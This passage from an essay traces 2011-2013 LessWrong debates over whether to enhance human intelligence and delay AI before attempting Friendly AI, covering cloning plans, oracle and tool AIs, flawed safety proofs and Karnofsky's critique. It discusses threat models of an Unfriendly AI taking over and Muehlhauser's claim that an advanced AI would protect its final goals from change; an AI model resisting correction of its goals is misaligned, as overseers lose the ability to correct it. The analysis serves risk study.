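He concluded that an obvious alternative was to invest in cloning or embryo selection (choosing among several embryos by their genes). Meanwhile, he argued, people should work to reduce the risk of extinction, for example by trying to "delay all significant AI efforts", until those technologies had produced adult genius researchers. They could also try drugs or brain surgery, or push for brain emulation (uploading) and then enhance the emulated minds.

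Wei Dai did not claim to have proved the premises. He presented the first as an assumption and said the fifth was safe to assume. The second, third and fourth were his attempt to explain part of what he called an intuition that people at their current intelligence had a low chance of building a Friendly AI, even with unlimited money, and a high risk of causing an Unfriendly one. He thought nobody had good formal tools for this kind of uncertainty, which concerned logic and philosophy more than facts. He thought people could train their intuitions by studying the history of AI and philosophy or by learning about common biases, but he doubted this would be enough to bring people with such different intuitions into agreement.

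Wei Dai's argument was therefore open to Yudkowsky's 2004 warning that nobody can say how hard a problem is without knowing how to solve it. But anyone choosing a strategy has to assume something about the difficulty, and the institute assumed that a small team of living people might be good enough. Wei Dai observed that if Friendly AI were known to need at least ten people with an IQ of 200, there would be little point in trying to build it first, but nobody knew whether it did.

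### Two thresholds and a curve

Together, the second, third and fourth premises imply that humans are probably not yet intelligent enough to build a Friendly AI. Building one is harder than building a careless AI, as Yudkowsky had argued in 2004, so it cannot require less intelligence. The conclusion follows if humans have only just become intelligent enough to build a careless AI and a Friendly one requires appreciably more intelligence.

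Wei Dai's "probably" depends on how far humans are above the lower threshold and how far apart the two thresholds are, and Wei Dai could measure neither distance. A commenter questioned the first by pointing out that humans seem barely clever enough for many things when those things first become possible. An observer in 1900 might have said the same about powered flight, but would have learned little from it about what engineers could do over the next century.

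The fifth premise is easier to accept. People with very little ability cannot build anything dangerous, and people with enough ability will build what they intended. People in between can make a machine that improves itself but cannot give it the right goals.

This curve creates a difficulty that Wei Dai did not discuss. People who are only just able to build an Unfriendly AI are probably on its rising side, so making them a little more intelligent would make an accident more likely. Enhancement reduces the risk only if it moves researchers past the peak. A programme that stopped halfway, or had modest first results, could leave the world worse off unless somebody was also holding AI back.

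He also preferred enhancement because he thought that, if it went wrong, the future was more likely to reflect human values at least in part. Even a ruthless enhanced person would probably care about some things that other people care about, while an AI with the wrong goals might care about none of them. This makes failure less bad, but it doesn't make the enhanced people more likely to succeed.

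A commenter challenged the first premise in a different way, asking why anyone wanted a Singularity at all if the aim was to cure ageing, end scarcity and settle space. The commenter argued that ordinary humans might do these things eventually, and that a group of people with an IQ of about 250 might do them sooner. That group could then take their time over AI, using machines of ordinary human intelligence to help with the theory before building better ones. Another commenter doubted that anyone understood AI well enough to increase its intelligence in such careful steps.

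Wei Dai's premise still holds despite this challenge because it is about danger rather than benefits. He thought a world with no intelligence above the human level was unlikely to stay that way for billions of years, whatever people wanted. But the commenter had found a reason to wait longer. Goertzel had complained that holding back AI was killing his grandmother, and that complaint is much weaker if enhanced people can cure diseases while AI is delayed.

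Wei Dai also did not define "significant", so it is unclear what his delay would have covered. One commenter described an AI that could solve any well-specified mathematical problem but had no goals in the outside world. It could help cure diseases and design the equipment for uploading, and it might be far easier to build than the dangerous kind. Delaying such tools would slow down enhancement as well, but exempting them would require somebody to show that they were as harmless as the commenter supposed. Wei Dai was inclined to disagree, but he thought the matter deserved a longer discussion.

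### Ten thousand von Neumanns

The following March, in *Modest Superintelligences* (Wei Dai, 2012), Wei Dai estimated the cost of cloning. He proposed raising 100,000 clones with von Neumann's level of intelligence and indoctrinating them from birth to work together towards a goal, such as building the next stage, ten billion emulations of von Neumann running at ten times human speed. He meant the plan to work even if an intelligence explosion was impossible.

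He estimated that the clones would cost about $100 billion, comparable to the Apollo programme, at $10 million each. These figures do not match 100,000 clones, which would cost $1 trillion at that price. The $100 billion would pay for 10,000, the number several commenters used.

Biology was a bigger obstacle than money to making people more capable. One commenter pointed out that nobody could yet clone a human, and the method used on Dolly the sheep would produce huge numbers of miscarriages, early deaths and damaged children for each success. Embryo selection was already possible but weak. Parents could choose from perhaps six embryos, so selection might add only 8 to 12 IQ points even if scientists understood the genetics of intelligence almost perfectly. The commenter thought that making many eggs from stem cells would make selection much more powerful, but warned that forecasts of such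 medical advances had often been wrong.

Another commenter, Donald Hobson, raised a statistical objection. If von Neumann was one in a billion, which puts him about six standard deviations above average, and genes account for half of the variation in intelligence, then the best guess is that he owed half of his lead to his genes and half to upbringing and luck. His clones would inherit only the genetic half. A typical clone would be three standard deviations above average, with an IQ of about 145, which roughly one person in 750 reaches.

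In 2011 Wei Dai defined a genius as someone with an IQ of 180 or more. Under Hobson's assumptions, about 35 of 10,000 clones would be expected to reach that level. The same bell curve implies that about 340 such people are already alive in a population of seven billion.

Wei Dai asked whether the best upbringing that $10 million could buy would make a difference. It might, though somebody else noted that von Neumann may have come from an unusually able family, in which case his genes probably explain more of his ability. Even so, copying him looks like a poor way to get thousands more extraordinary people. Repeated selection is more promising. In 2025 Wei Dai credited Carl Shulman with discussing "iterated embryo selection" in 2009. Laboratories would grow eggs and sperm from selected embryos, combine them and select again, repeating this for several generations without waiting for anyone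 to grow up.

A third commenter suggested hiring brilliant people who were already alive. Wei Dai expected the ten thousand most intelligent people in the world to achieve much less than ten thousand copies of the most intelligent one, partly because copies with the same upbringing would have similar values and cooperate more easily. He said that if he was wrong, he would be happy to gather the ten thousand living people instead. This would save at least twenty years, which matters a great deal when each year brings some risk that somebody builds an Unfriendly AI.

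### What waiting costs and what delay buys

Suppose, using invented numbers, that enhanced researchers will be ready in 35 years, after ten years to develop the technology and 25 for the children to grow up and learn the subject. They would then have a 40 per cent chance of building a Friendly AI. People alive today would have a 10 per cent chance if they tried to build one directly, and failure is fatal.

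Let *h* be the chance in any year that somebody launches an Unfriendly AI while the world waits. Waiting then leads to a Friendly AI with probability

0.4 × (1 − *h*)³⁵

| Yearly chance of Unfriendly AI | Chance of getting through 35 years | Success if people wait | Success if people build directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49% | 20% | 10% |
| 5% | 17% | 7% | 10% |
| 2.5%, after delay halves the 5% | 41% | 16% | 10% |

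If the risk is 2 per cent a year, waiting doubles the chance of success. At 5 per cent, waiting lowers it, because the enhanced researchers, though four times as likely to succeed, will probably never get to try. Halving that risk to 2.5 per cent makes waiting the better choice again. The two strategies are equally good at about 3.9 per cent a year.

The delay need not be complete. A partial ban, or a successful campaign to persuade the leading laboratories, could be enough if it cut the yearly risk from 5 per cent to below 3.9 per cent. Faster enhancement would help too. With the risk still at 5 per cent, waiting would be as good as building AI directly if the researchers were ready in 27 years instead of 35. The 35-year figure is invented, but it is not wildly different from what people on LessWrong expected. One commenter on the July outline thought that the first adults born through embryo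 selection for intelligence would appear within thirty years. Another dismissed genetic engineering as "almost totally impotent" because it was so slow.

Assuming a constant yearly risk is a simplification. Yudkowsky thought AI would become easier to build as computers improved, so most of the danger would come towards the end of the wait. A delay that held only for the first ten years, when few people could have built an AI anyway, would achieve much less than one that held for the last ten.

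The example also treats the two strategies as separate, though Wei Dai thought that trying to build a Friendly AI would raise the risk from everyone else. This was an important part of his reply to the next objection.

### Whether there is time

A commenter guessed that Yudkowsky and Nesov would reply to him that if humans are intelligent enough to build an Unfriendly AI, economic, political and psychological forces will lead people to build one within a few decades. Raising a generation of geniuses will probably take longer, they would say, so any plan that does not deal directly with those forces will fail.

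Wei Dai replied that building a Friendly AI was probably not fast enough either, since an Unfriendly one looked significantly easier to build. He also listed ways the attempt could make matters worse. Many people are competitive and would work harder on AI if they saw somebody else trying to build one. Without nearly perfect secrecy, the Friendly AI team would leak ideas and code to developers who cared less about safety. The team might build an Unfriendly AI by accident. It would also struggle to campaign for a delay while trying to build an AI itself.

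The last point identifies a conflict between two meanings of "pause". A group that asks others to stop is more convincing if it has stopped too. If the institute had asked a government to restrict AI research while working on its own superintelligence, officials could reasonably have suspected it of trying to get rid of competitors, and rival researchers would have said so. Wei Dai had already complained in 2010 that the institute's ties to AI builders undercut its warnings, and he was now applying the same reasoning to the institute's own project.

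It might have avoided some of this suspicion by doing only theoretical work and promising not to build anything. Someone in the discussion of the July post asked whether researchers should go further and avoid "dual use" subjects, which would help to build an Unfriendly AI just as much as a Friendly one. The questioner thought it was safe to study what morality is, but considered reasoning under logical uncertainty dangerous and, to a lesser extent, decision theory. Keeping dangerous results secret was unlikely to work for long. Yudkowsky had listed decision theory among the fields that already held some of the knowledge needed for Friendly AI, so avoiding dual use subjects would have restricted his programme considerably.

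Wei Dai also thought that human intelligence enhancement was more likely than Friendly AI to arrive before an Unfriendly AI. A Friendly AI is at least as hard to build as an Unfriendly one, so people who try to build one directly have to finish the harder task before anyone finishes the easier one. The difficulty of enhancing human intelligence isn't logically tied to the difficulty of building AI in this way, and could turn out to be much lower.

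This is a good reason not to assume that enhancement must lose the race, but it overlooks that enhanced people would still have to build the Friendly AI. His strategy needs enhancement first and then Friendly AI, both before the first Unfriendly AI, and it helps only if better researchers save more time than it takes to produce them. A delay helps with both stages. The missing connection could also work against him, since enhancement might be much harder than AI.

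One commenter suspected that, at least for enhancement as powerful as Wei Dai wanted. He took the possibility seriously enough to ask LessWrong on 28 September 2011 for backup plans in case "seed AI turns out to be easy". A seed AI starts simple and improves itself. If it was easy to build, AI would probably arrive before enhancement unless it was delayed for a long time.

In his chapter on global risk, Yudkowsky had given reasons for not waiting, and Wei Dai answered them briefly in the comments. Wei Dai thought it plausible that Unfriendly AI is about as hard as human enhancement and that Friendly AI is much harder. If so, he argued, work on Friendly AI does harm, because it takes resources from enhancement and in other ways makes an Unfriendly AI more likely to come first. Justin Shovelain had reached much the same view and made a similar case in a document then circulating privately.

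A commenter suggested that people who accepted this could still do useful work. Some organisation, the commenter wrote, should plan how to use uploading or enhancement once it existed, perhaps by preparing to run the first team of fast uploaded researchers or by writing better textbooks for whoever came later. The commenter did not think this was urgent yet but expected it to be a clear priority in twenty years, when it might be too late for some of the most important work.

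### Intelligence and accumulated knowledge

Other objections concerned the thresholds themselves. One commenter argued that people build things using both their intelligence and a growing body of earlier discoveries. Humans invented both windmills and space shuttles without becoming a different species in between, so the commenter would not be surprised if the same level of intelligence were enough for both Unfriendly and Friendly AI.

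Wei Dai asked whether people at some level of intelligence might have invented windmills but never space shuttles. He wrote that a windmill needs some feeling for mechanics and a lot of trial and error, while a shuttle needs higher mathematics and computers, which people below a certain IQ cannot understand, let alone invent. The commenter replied that a less able species would probably develop space shuttles too, though it would take much longer, if it discovered how to organise science and its civilisation lasted long enough.

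The same disagreement appeared when a commenter looked 500 years ahead. The commenter dated probability theory to the last 500 years, utility theory to the last 100 and a formal theory of causes to the last 50. At a cautious rate of one fundamental breakthrough per century, people would make five more in the next 500 years, and by then would be well past the point of barely being able to build an AI.

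Wei Dai answered that he was thinking of a century at most. If AI took longer than that, he said, uploading or enhancement would probably arrive first without any special effort, and nobody would have to choose between the strategies. The commenter found Wei Dai's intuition much more plausible with that limit. Someone else preferred 150 years, because civilisation might suffer a setback and uploading might be harder than it looked.

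This exchange changed the argument more than either side acknowledged. The second premise was originally that people below a certain intelligence have almost no chance of building a Friendly AI. With a deadline, the premise becomes that they cannot build one *in time*, so more time could substitute for more intelligence. If ordinary researchers would need 200 years, delaying AI by 200 years would work as well as producing a generation of geniuses. The objection therefore weakens the case for enhancement but not the case for delay. Enhancement still matters because hardly anyone thinks a ban could last two centuries.

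Another commenter thought human intelligence mattered little, because people with the same genes as the first makers of flint axes would still build advanced machines with the help of slightly less advanced ones. That is a fair point about ability, but machines that make researchers more productive would help careless teams as well as careful ones. Friendly AI would take less time to develop, but it would not necessarily be more likely to arrive before other AI.

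### What the geniuses would work on

The most damaging objection is about motives. One commenter said that getting very intelligent people to reduce the danger from AI "is itself an alignment problem". Such people might decide to speed AI up, or take no interest in it.

Wei Dai expected the gap in difficulty between building a Friendly AI and an Unfriendly one to be smaller for smarter people, so they would be less tempted to save time by neglecting safety. He also expected the danger to be more obvious to them. When a critic asked for evidence that the gap would be noticeably smaller for researchers of von Neumann's ability, Wei Dai offered none. He said that if even they could not attempt a Friendly AI without unacceptable risk, he expected them to realise this and look for a more indirect route, such as first creating a larger community of emulated geniuses. He added that they would have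 to be at least as rational as the people already discussing the problem.

The cloning plan relied on upbringing to shape the clones' motives, and readers of *Modest Superintelligences* were not reassured. One thought that raising children to reliably pursue a chosen goal was more far-fetched than making them intelligent. Another replied that the upbringing did not have to be very reliable, and that giving the children Yudkowsky's essays at a young age might be enough. Others brought up the rebelliousness of young men and said the plan sounded totalitarian. Someone asked what would happen if the clones built a superintelligence that carried out their own extrapolated wishes and ignored everyone else's. Hibbard's question from 2003 applies here with little change: who would have the right to raise such people and let them decide for everyone else?

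When Wei Dai reopened the dispute in 2025, Steven Byrnes made a more general version of the objection, in a comment he described as about three-quarters honest opinion and one-quarter devil's advocacy. He wrote that most of today's geniuses do not work on Friendly AI, and he thought they had done more to advance unfriendly AI. The simplest assumption, he argued, is that a world with more geniuses would make faster progress on everything, including both AI capabilities and safety, and would reach the same outcome, "probably doom", sooner.

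A short sum makes his assumption precise. Let safety require *S* years of a genius's work and dangerous AI require *C*. Let there be *N* geniuses, and let a share *s* of them work on safety while the rest work on AI. Safety comes first if

*S* / (*s* × *N*) < *C* / ((1 − *s*) × *N*)

*N* cancels out, which leaves the condition *s* > *S* / (*S* + *C*). If safety takes ten times as much work, 91 per cent of the geniuses have to work on it, whether there are a hundred of them or a million.

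Byrnes considered whether enhancement might still help by carrying people past a dangerous range in which they are clever enough to advance AI but not clever enough to see that they shouldn't. This idea is close to Wei Dai's curve, but Byrnes did not think it fitted the people he could observe, whose intelligence seemed to have little to do with whether they recognised the danger and acted sensibly on it. He also considered whether a more intelligent public might lead to better decisions. But that would take tens of millions of enhanced people, and millions of people are already more intelligent than some of those who run governments and AI companies, yet are not in charge of them.

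He was more sympathetic to selecting embryos for personality as well as intelligence, but the science for it did not exist. In December 2025 he added that even if it did, he saw no reason to expect parents to use it mainly to have truth-seeking children who would work on the problem. They might be just as likely to have more children who grew up to run AI companies.

The observation about living geniuses is good evidence about what happens when nobody directs them, but weaker evidence about a programme that recruited or raised people for one purpose. Such a programme, however, faces the objections to indoctrination. Wei Dai could also reject the assumption that extra intelligence helps both kinds of work equally. If Friendly AI depends on a few very hard ideas and dangerous AI on a larger number of easier ones, more able researchers would reduce *S* by more than *C*. He believed something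 like this in 2011, but his only support for it was the intuition about thresholds.

Delay is another possible solution. If people could stop most work on dangerous AI, the share of geniuses working on safety could rise above 91 per cent without anyone controlling what they cared about. But the restrictions would have to last until the enhanced researchers had grown up and finished their work. Wei Dai had written only of delaying AI until the technologies produced results, and the danger would be greatest if the delay ended just as thousands of new geniuses were choosing their careers.

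Byrnes favoured trying to delay AI but doubted anyone could do it for very long. He thought a superintelligence would need new ideas more than a lot of computing power, and that people were already making progress on those ideas. If he is right, limits on computers would do little to slow a generation selected for its ability to come up with such ideas.

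## How the argument was received, 2011 to 2013

Wei Dai had expected more opposition to his 2011 argument for delaying AI. Few readers defended the rival strategy, AI first, even as an intuition. Dai reported that Justin Shovelain had been circulating a paper arguing for IA first, the view that people should enhance human intelligence before attempting a Friendly AI. Shovelain said that most of the two dozen people he had shown it to agreed with it or nearly did.

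This is weak evidence of wide support, since Shovelain picked the readers and reported the count himself. He never published the paper, so nobody could test its argument publicly. But the count suggests that the idea did not fade simply because those who heard it thought it foolish.

### The institute takes up the question

In early 2012, Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's executive director, began a LessWrong series called *AI Risk and Opportunity*. It opened with Wei Dai's question about which way "we" should nudge the future. The introduction listed 25 strategic questions. One, from a workshop held after the institute's 2011 conference, was how hard it would be to stabilise the world so that people could work on Friendly AI slowly, which came close to asking about a pause. Another was which open problems were safe to discuss.

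In the comments, a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute said he doubted that anyone could have Friendly AI ready in time, and thought attempts to stop people building dangerous AIs were unlikely to succeed. He wanted to steer developers towards an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, and saw no drawback in this.

Wei Dai suggested that the right course might be to press developers not to build a general AI of any kind. He thought an oracle was a short step from an Unfriendly AI but a long way from a Friendly one. Another reader added that safety guidelines for oracles might lead AI researchers to believe they had dealt with the danger, which would make it harder to argue against building general AI. The oracle's defender replied that getting them to admit there might be a safety problem was over 90 per cent of the battle.

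Offering developers a partial safeguard might have helped if they were going to build an AI anyway, but it would have given them a reason to go ahead if somebody could otherwise have talked them out of it. Nobody in the discussion had evidence about how persuadable the developers were.

### Asking AI researchers to slow down

Muehlhauser and his colleague Anna Salamon had written a paper recommending faster research on AI safety and slower research on AI capabilities. In April 2012 he put this recommendation to Pei Wang, a researcher at Temple University who edited the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*. The two could not agree on it (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012, *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*).

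Wang thought that banning research because of "imaginary risks" would harm humanity as much as risky research would. He believed an intelligent system's goals change with its experience, so its makers could not design a safe AI, just as parents could not choose to have a baby who would never commit a crime. He thought people would have to make AIs safe by educating them, and would learn how by working with "baby AGIs". He said nobody had the evidence or arguments to ask others to slow down.

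Muehlhauser replied that an advanced AI would have a reason to protect its final goals from change, because it is more likely to achieve them if it keeps them. He also asked whether Wang would apply his rule to other fields, and whether scientists should make bird flu deadlier to humans on the ground that more research on everything brings more safety.

A LessWrong reader noticed that Wang's account supported half of the proposal he was rejecting. If nobody can design a safe AI, funding safety research has little point, but there is good reason to stop funding capabilities research. The reader also wrote that people are bad at raising children, and that an AI child would lack the drives and physical limits that make most humans predictable. Wang could answer that the danger was speculative, but the impossibility of a safe design did not help his case for continuing capabilities research.

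Muehlhauser wanted people to solve as much of the safety problem as possible before anyone learned how to build a general AI. This gave the slowdown a purpose and a rough end point. He proposed no way to enforce it, and the institute was still pursuing a Friendly AI.

### Muehlhauser's verdict on enhancement

The series turned to intelligence enhancement on 27 September 2013, after a gap of nearly eighteen months, with the post "Intelligence Amplification and Friendly AI". Muehlhauser had Shovelain's old notes to work from, and Wei Dai, Carl Shulman and Yudkowsky commented on his draft. Wei Dai came across the post again in 2025 and wrote in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that it was apparently a reply to Shovelain's paper and his own.

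Muehlhauser expected the world to settle into one of four stable states within a couple of centuries: Friendly AI, Unfriendly AI, extinction from some other cause, or a world government powerful enough to prevent general AI. So he thought a lasting ban was possible, but he much preferred Friendly AI.

The main argument for enhancement was that building a Friendly AI might take a large team of people with IQs above 200, while people with IQs between 130 and 170 might be able to build an Unfriendly one given a few more decades, plenty of computing power, and trial and error. Enhanced people might also be more rational and so more likely to notice the danger. Shulman had suggested another benefit, that enhancement might make the designers' understanding matter more than before, relative to hardware and accumulated knowledge, in AI development.

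But nearly everyone would want a powerful enhancement technology, and its spread would speed up science and economic growth. Friendly AI researchers would gain an advantage only if they could keep it to themselves. Muehlhauser thought this would be very hard unless the technique carried something like a 10 per cent risk of cancer, in which case perhaps only the most devoted would use it. One reader suggested that the institute could instead pay for embryo selection for its employees, who could raise their children to care about Friendly AI.

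Muehlhauser doubted that solving the problem required IQs of 200. He thought people with IQs between 130 and 170 could do it in 50 to 150 years, provided they worked on the right problems and were not racing against the easier task of building an Unfriendly AI. If they failed, he expected it to be for lack of rationality and philosophical skill, and he was not confident that either improved with IQ above about 140. He knew too many very intelligent people who would consider it a success if an AI maximised a mathematical measure of complexity.

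Muehlhauser gave little evidence for this. He linked to a study as a sign that atheism, which he took to indicate rationality, continued to rise with IQ above 140. A reader could not find this in the study, and Muehlhauser conceded that it showed only that the most prestigious scientists were more atheistic than other scientists. He said he had separate reasons for thinking that they also had higher IQs, but that setting out all his evidence would take many hours.

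His main concerns were philosophical skill and economic growth. He leaned "sadly" towards the view that a world with slower economic growth had a better chance of getting Friendly AI, so he could not be enthusiastic about a technology that would speed everything up. He admitted that a piece of economic news had recently delighted him before he remembered that, by his own reasoning, it was bad.

This objection holds only if faster growth is harmful, which requires it to speed up AI research more than safety research, for instance by making computers cheaper. The post contained no argument that it would. If enhancement doubled the speed of both kinds of research, they would still finish in the same order.

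His estimate of 50 to 150 years also supports delay more than he acknowledged. He had agreed with Goertzel that general AI was likely within the century, which had 87 years left. If so, ordinary researchers might well need more time than they had, and slowing AI could give them that time without making anyone more intelligent. Yet his list of ways to improve the odds covered direct research, strategy, enhancement, brain emulation, better institutions and a larger community, but not delaying AI.

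One commenter thought that, besides asking whether a team with IQs of 150 could build a Friendly AI, Muehlhauser should also ask how often such a team would wrongly think it had succeeded.

### Whether a careful team would stop itself

Shulman, who worked mainly on strategy for the institute, had an answer to that worry, which Wei Dai quoted in *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame* (2013). If the team was otherwise as good as it could be, Shulman expected it to adopt very high standards of proof and recognise its own limits and biases. One of the main reasons for having a small team was that it could "actually stop and abandon" a design that nobody could show to be safe. Yudkowsky called this "halt, melt, and catch fire", a phrase he had used for his own decision to stop in 2002.

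Wei Dai was more afraid of a design that the team *could* show to be safe, because the proof might contain a mistake or be valid but rest on a wrong definition of safety. He knew of many such cases in cryptography, where researchers had spent decades learning how to prove systems secure and were still getting it wrong. He expected Friendliness to be much harder to prove, and he did not expect researchers to have decades to improve their methods.

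A team that stops when it lacks a proof is protected against known ignorance. It is not protected against a mistake that it takes for a proof. To see how much this matters, let *s* be the share of the team's candidate designs that are really safe, and let *e* be the chance that the team approves an unsafe one by mistake. If it approves every safe design, the probability that an approved design is safe is

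*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *e*)

If one design in twenty is safe, a team that wrongly approves 10 per cent of unsafe designs will be right in only a third of its approvals. Even with an error rate of 1 per cent, about one in six approved designs would be fatal. High standards can therefore leave a large risk if safe designs are rare, as everyone at the institute agreed they were.

Another reason for the institute to assemble a team was to find out whether Friendly AI was feasible and then go ahead or give up. Wei Dai found this sensible but thought the investigation itself might be dangerous, because the researchers might overestimate their abilities, feel unable to abandon years of work, or become attached to being the people solving the problem.

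In 2025 a commenter thought Shulman's prediction had largely come true, because MIRI later did confidential research, concluded that it would not work and changed course. That is good evidence that the organisation could give up a failing programme, but it has little bearing on Wei Dai's fear, because MIRI never had a finished design that it believed it had proved safe.

### Karnofsky's 90 per cent

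Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Wei Dai's fear as an argument against the institute. Readers had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the institute, and Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) why GiveWell did not plan to recommend it to donors. Muehlhauser saw a draft and largely accepted the criticism. He said the complaints were either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing.

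In his opening objection, Karnofsky imagined that the institute had built a superintelligence and had a formal argument that the machine's goals were Friendly. In this scenario, the institute believed the argument was airtight, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it. Even then, Karnofsky put the chance that switching the machine on would lead to an outcome as bad as an Unfriendly AI at more than 90 per cent.

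He quoted Wei Dai's comment about cryptography and said it understated the risk, because the programmers' values might be catastrophic in ways nobody had foreseen, even if the machine followed them exactly. Or the goals might be fine but the machine's picture of the world wrong, and the error might not show until the machine had already made major changes. These examples reflected his general belief that complicated plans usually fail when people cannot test and correct them as they go.

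He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. It depends heavily on whether the 100 experts would make the same mistake. If each had a 90 per cent chance of missing a fatal flaw, and their errors were independent, the chance that all of them missed it would be about 1 in 38,000. For that chance to reach 90 per cent, they would have to share a blind spot. There is some evidence from cryptography that this can happen. Wei Dai pointed out in 2025 that whole research communities had accepted published security proofs for years before somebody noticed a false assumption, for instance about what an attacker could do. These cases show that experts can share a mistake, but they don't establish a rate as high as 90 per cent.

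Karnofsky believed that designing Friendly goals was probably "beyond the abilities even of the best team of humans", which is close to Wei Dai's idea of a minimum intelligence for the task. But he recommended building tools instead of agents, rather than enhancing people or halting research. A tool produces an answer and people decide what to do with it, while an agent acts on its own conclusions. He thought this distinction could reduce the risk more than any theory of Friendliness, and that the institute was increasing the danger by encouraging people to build agents.

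People can check a tool's advice before they follow it, which restores some of the feedback that Karnofsky thought the institute's plan lacked. But the proposal has the same weakness that Wei Dai had found in oracles. Once developers can make a powerful tool, one of them may turn it into an agent. If Karnofsky was right about agents, somebody would have to prevent that, and he did not say in his objection who would.

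In a separate LessWrong thread, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 1*, a reader answered that even a dedicated team might fail, but that not trying would almost certainly lead to an Unfriendly AI. This is correct if somebody is bound to launch one soon, because a 10 per cent chance of success is then better than none. But if people can delay the other projects, a team with a 10 per cent chance should wait until its chances improve.

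Another reader expected humans to have help from several generations of machines that were far better at finding proofs but did not improve themselves. That help would reduce the danger of a faulty proof, but it would do less about a wrong definition of safety, because a machine can correctly prove a theorem that is not the one people needed.

### A lead in theory only

Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala, who had recently become a researcher at the institute, doubted the plan for a reason unrelated to faulty proofs. In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan* (2013), they divided the plan into two steps. The institute would develop a perfect theory of Friendliness, then use it to build a safe general AI before anyone else built a general AI, safe or not.

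The institute led in the theory because almost no one else was working on it, though it had very few researchers. Fox and Sotala saw no reason to expect it to lead in building the AI itself. Existing designs such as Goertzel's OpenCog were large and untidy, and combined many methods whose interactions nobody could fully predict. The institute wanted an AI whose behaviour followed from a clear set of goals. Fox and Sotala thought a team willing to use imperfect rules of thumb would have a decisive advantage.

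Shane Legg had told Yudkowsky much the same in 2008, but this time the objection came partly from inside the institute. It also shows a limit of the restraint that Shulman expected. A careful team that abandons an unproven design will not destroy the world with it, but a less careful rival still could unless someone restrains that rival too.

### The record of philosophy

In a 2013 post, Wei Dai went further and argued that a rational team could already foresee that it would have to stop. A design for a Friendly AI contains many philosophical assumptions, for example about what people's preferences are and how to reason under uncertainty, and a superintelligence might make those assumptions permanent. But philosophers have fully solved almost none of their important problems, so a small team was unlikely to solve many of them. Dai asked why a team that was going to fall short of its own standard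 of proof would aim to build a Friendly AI.

One reader objected that the record is misleading because once people solve a philosophical problem, they stop calling it philosophical and hand it over to a science. Wei Dai replied that most of those problems had solutions that people could verify by checking a proof or running an experiment. He did not think solutions to the problems in Friendly AI could be verified that way.

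Yudkowsky thought the answers to hard philosophical questions should fit on a page once people had cleared up their confusion. He did not regard the failures of academic philosophers as evidence about himself, because they approached the problems so differently. He would have been more worried if the computer scientist Gary Drescher, who had independently reached the same view of free will, had spent decades failing to solve a problem with methods like Yudkowsky's.

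Wei Dai answered that a short solution can still be hard to find. For example, whether P equals NP is a famous open question in mathematics, yet its answer is just yes or no. He also said he was afraid that Yudkowsky would solve the problems "incorrectly while thinking that you've solved them correctly", not that he would fail and waste his donors' money. Yudkowsky used to say he had solved metaethics, the question of what moral claims mean and what could make them true, but Wei Dai had studied the solution and found it thoroughly unsatisfactory.

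Another critic doubted that anyone needed to solve these problems first. People might postpone the philosophy by building an AI that pursued whatever they would have wanted after thinking for longer, or one that left them in control. The critic would tentatively welcome anything that brought serious safety work forward by at least twice as much as it brought AI forward. The critic's earlier threshold had been 1.1 times, until Shulman argued for a higher one.

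Wei Dai thought competition would make this approach fail if AI improved gradually. After every advance, careful developers would need time to work out how to control the new system, while others deployed it immediately and took over more of the economy. He thought only a "singleton", a single power able to stop the others, could prevent this.

His own policy proposals followed the same reasoning. When someone asked him in 2013 whether he was considering a concrete policy alternative, he listed research on strategy, human intelligence enhancement, and Friendly AI problems that seemed unlikely to bring AI closer. He also wanted to push for a government to gain "an insurmountable tech lead" by enhancing people on a large scale. Such a government might be able to enforce a delay, which his 2011 argument had left to unspecified efforts. It would also have immense power over everyone else, and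 Hibbard's doubts about who should own the most powerful technology apply to it as much as to an AI company.

### Research that is hard to stop

Choosing only safe problems was difficult. In 2012 Wei Dai began to worry that work on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, might be dangerous. He had contributed to it himself, and wrote that he was "having trouble getting even myself to stop". He suspected that an AI might need the subject's insights into how a mind reasons about itself before it became truly dangerous. If so, he thought, the institute might be one of the most dangerous organisations in the world because it supported work on decision theory.

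He saw two general difficulties. Researchers cannot easily tell beforehand whether a problem is safe, and work is hard to slow down once it has momentum. The problems also lead into one another. Someone trying to understand coherent extrapolated volition has to ask what a preference is, which leads to decision theory, and then to how a mind should handle uncertainty about logic. Even if the first researchers were discreet, their publications would attract others who were not.

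Muehlhauser said that he and Yudkowsky accepted these points, but that open research had benefits too. Vladimir Nesov estimated the chance of never getting a Friendly AI at about 95 per cent if people did the research before brain emulation arrived, and 97 per cent if they waited. He favoured open research for the time being because the theory hardly existed yet, but expected that the work would have to become secret later.

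On Nesov's figures, the research raises the chance of success from 3 to 5 per cent. The gain is proportionally large, but both figures are guesses and only two points apart, so a small error in either could reverse it. Wei Dai thought Nesov was neglecting the other ways to succeed. If open research brought an Unfriendly AI closer, it would reduce the chance that enhanced or emulated people arrived in time.

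A commenter told Nesov that the institute should halt its research until it reached an agreement with Wei Dai and others who had reservations. The institute did not halt its research, and Wei Dai did not withdraw. A reader later noticed Wei Dai's name on the list for a MIRI workshop and asked whether he was worried about "throwing fuel on the fire". Another reader doubted the danger, arguing that the institute's work on self-reflection was more useful for keeping an AI's goals stable than for making it intelligent.

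His difficulty matters for every plan that relies on researchers holding back voluntarily. He had thought about the danger for years and had no investors to satisfy, yet he still found it hard to leave an interesting problem alone. This is only one person's experience, but developers with salaries and competitors would presumably find restraint harder.

### Why the proposal faded

After 2011, Wei Dai did little more to promote the IA-first approach. He explained in 2025 that campaigning for it had not seemed to be what he was best at, and that Shovelain's efforts had appeared to be gaining support. He did not know what became of those efforts and could not remember any later online discussion of the paper.

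Wei Dai suspected that Yudkowsky's determination to build Friendly AI directly had something to do with it, because many people deferred to Yudkowsky on strategy, but he said he had no direct evidence. Some remarks from the time support his suspicion. In the 2012 exchange about open research, Muehlhauser said that Yudkowsky seemed set on a small, secret team, "perhaps because he's thought about the situation longer and harder than I have". Muehlhauser said something similar in the October 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy, which is on Open Philanthropy's website.

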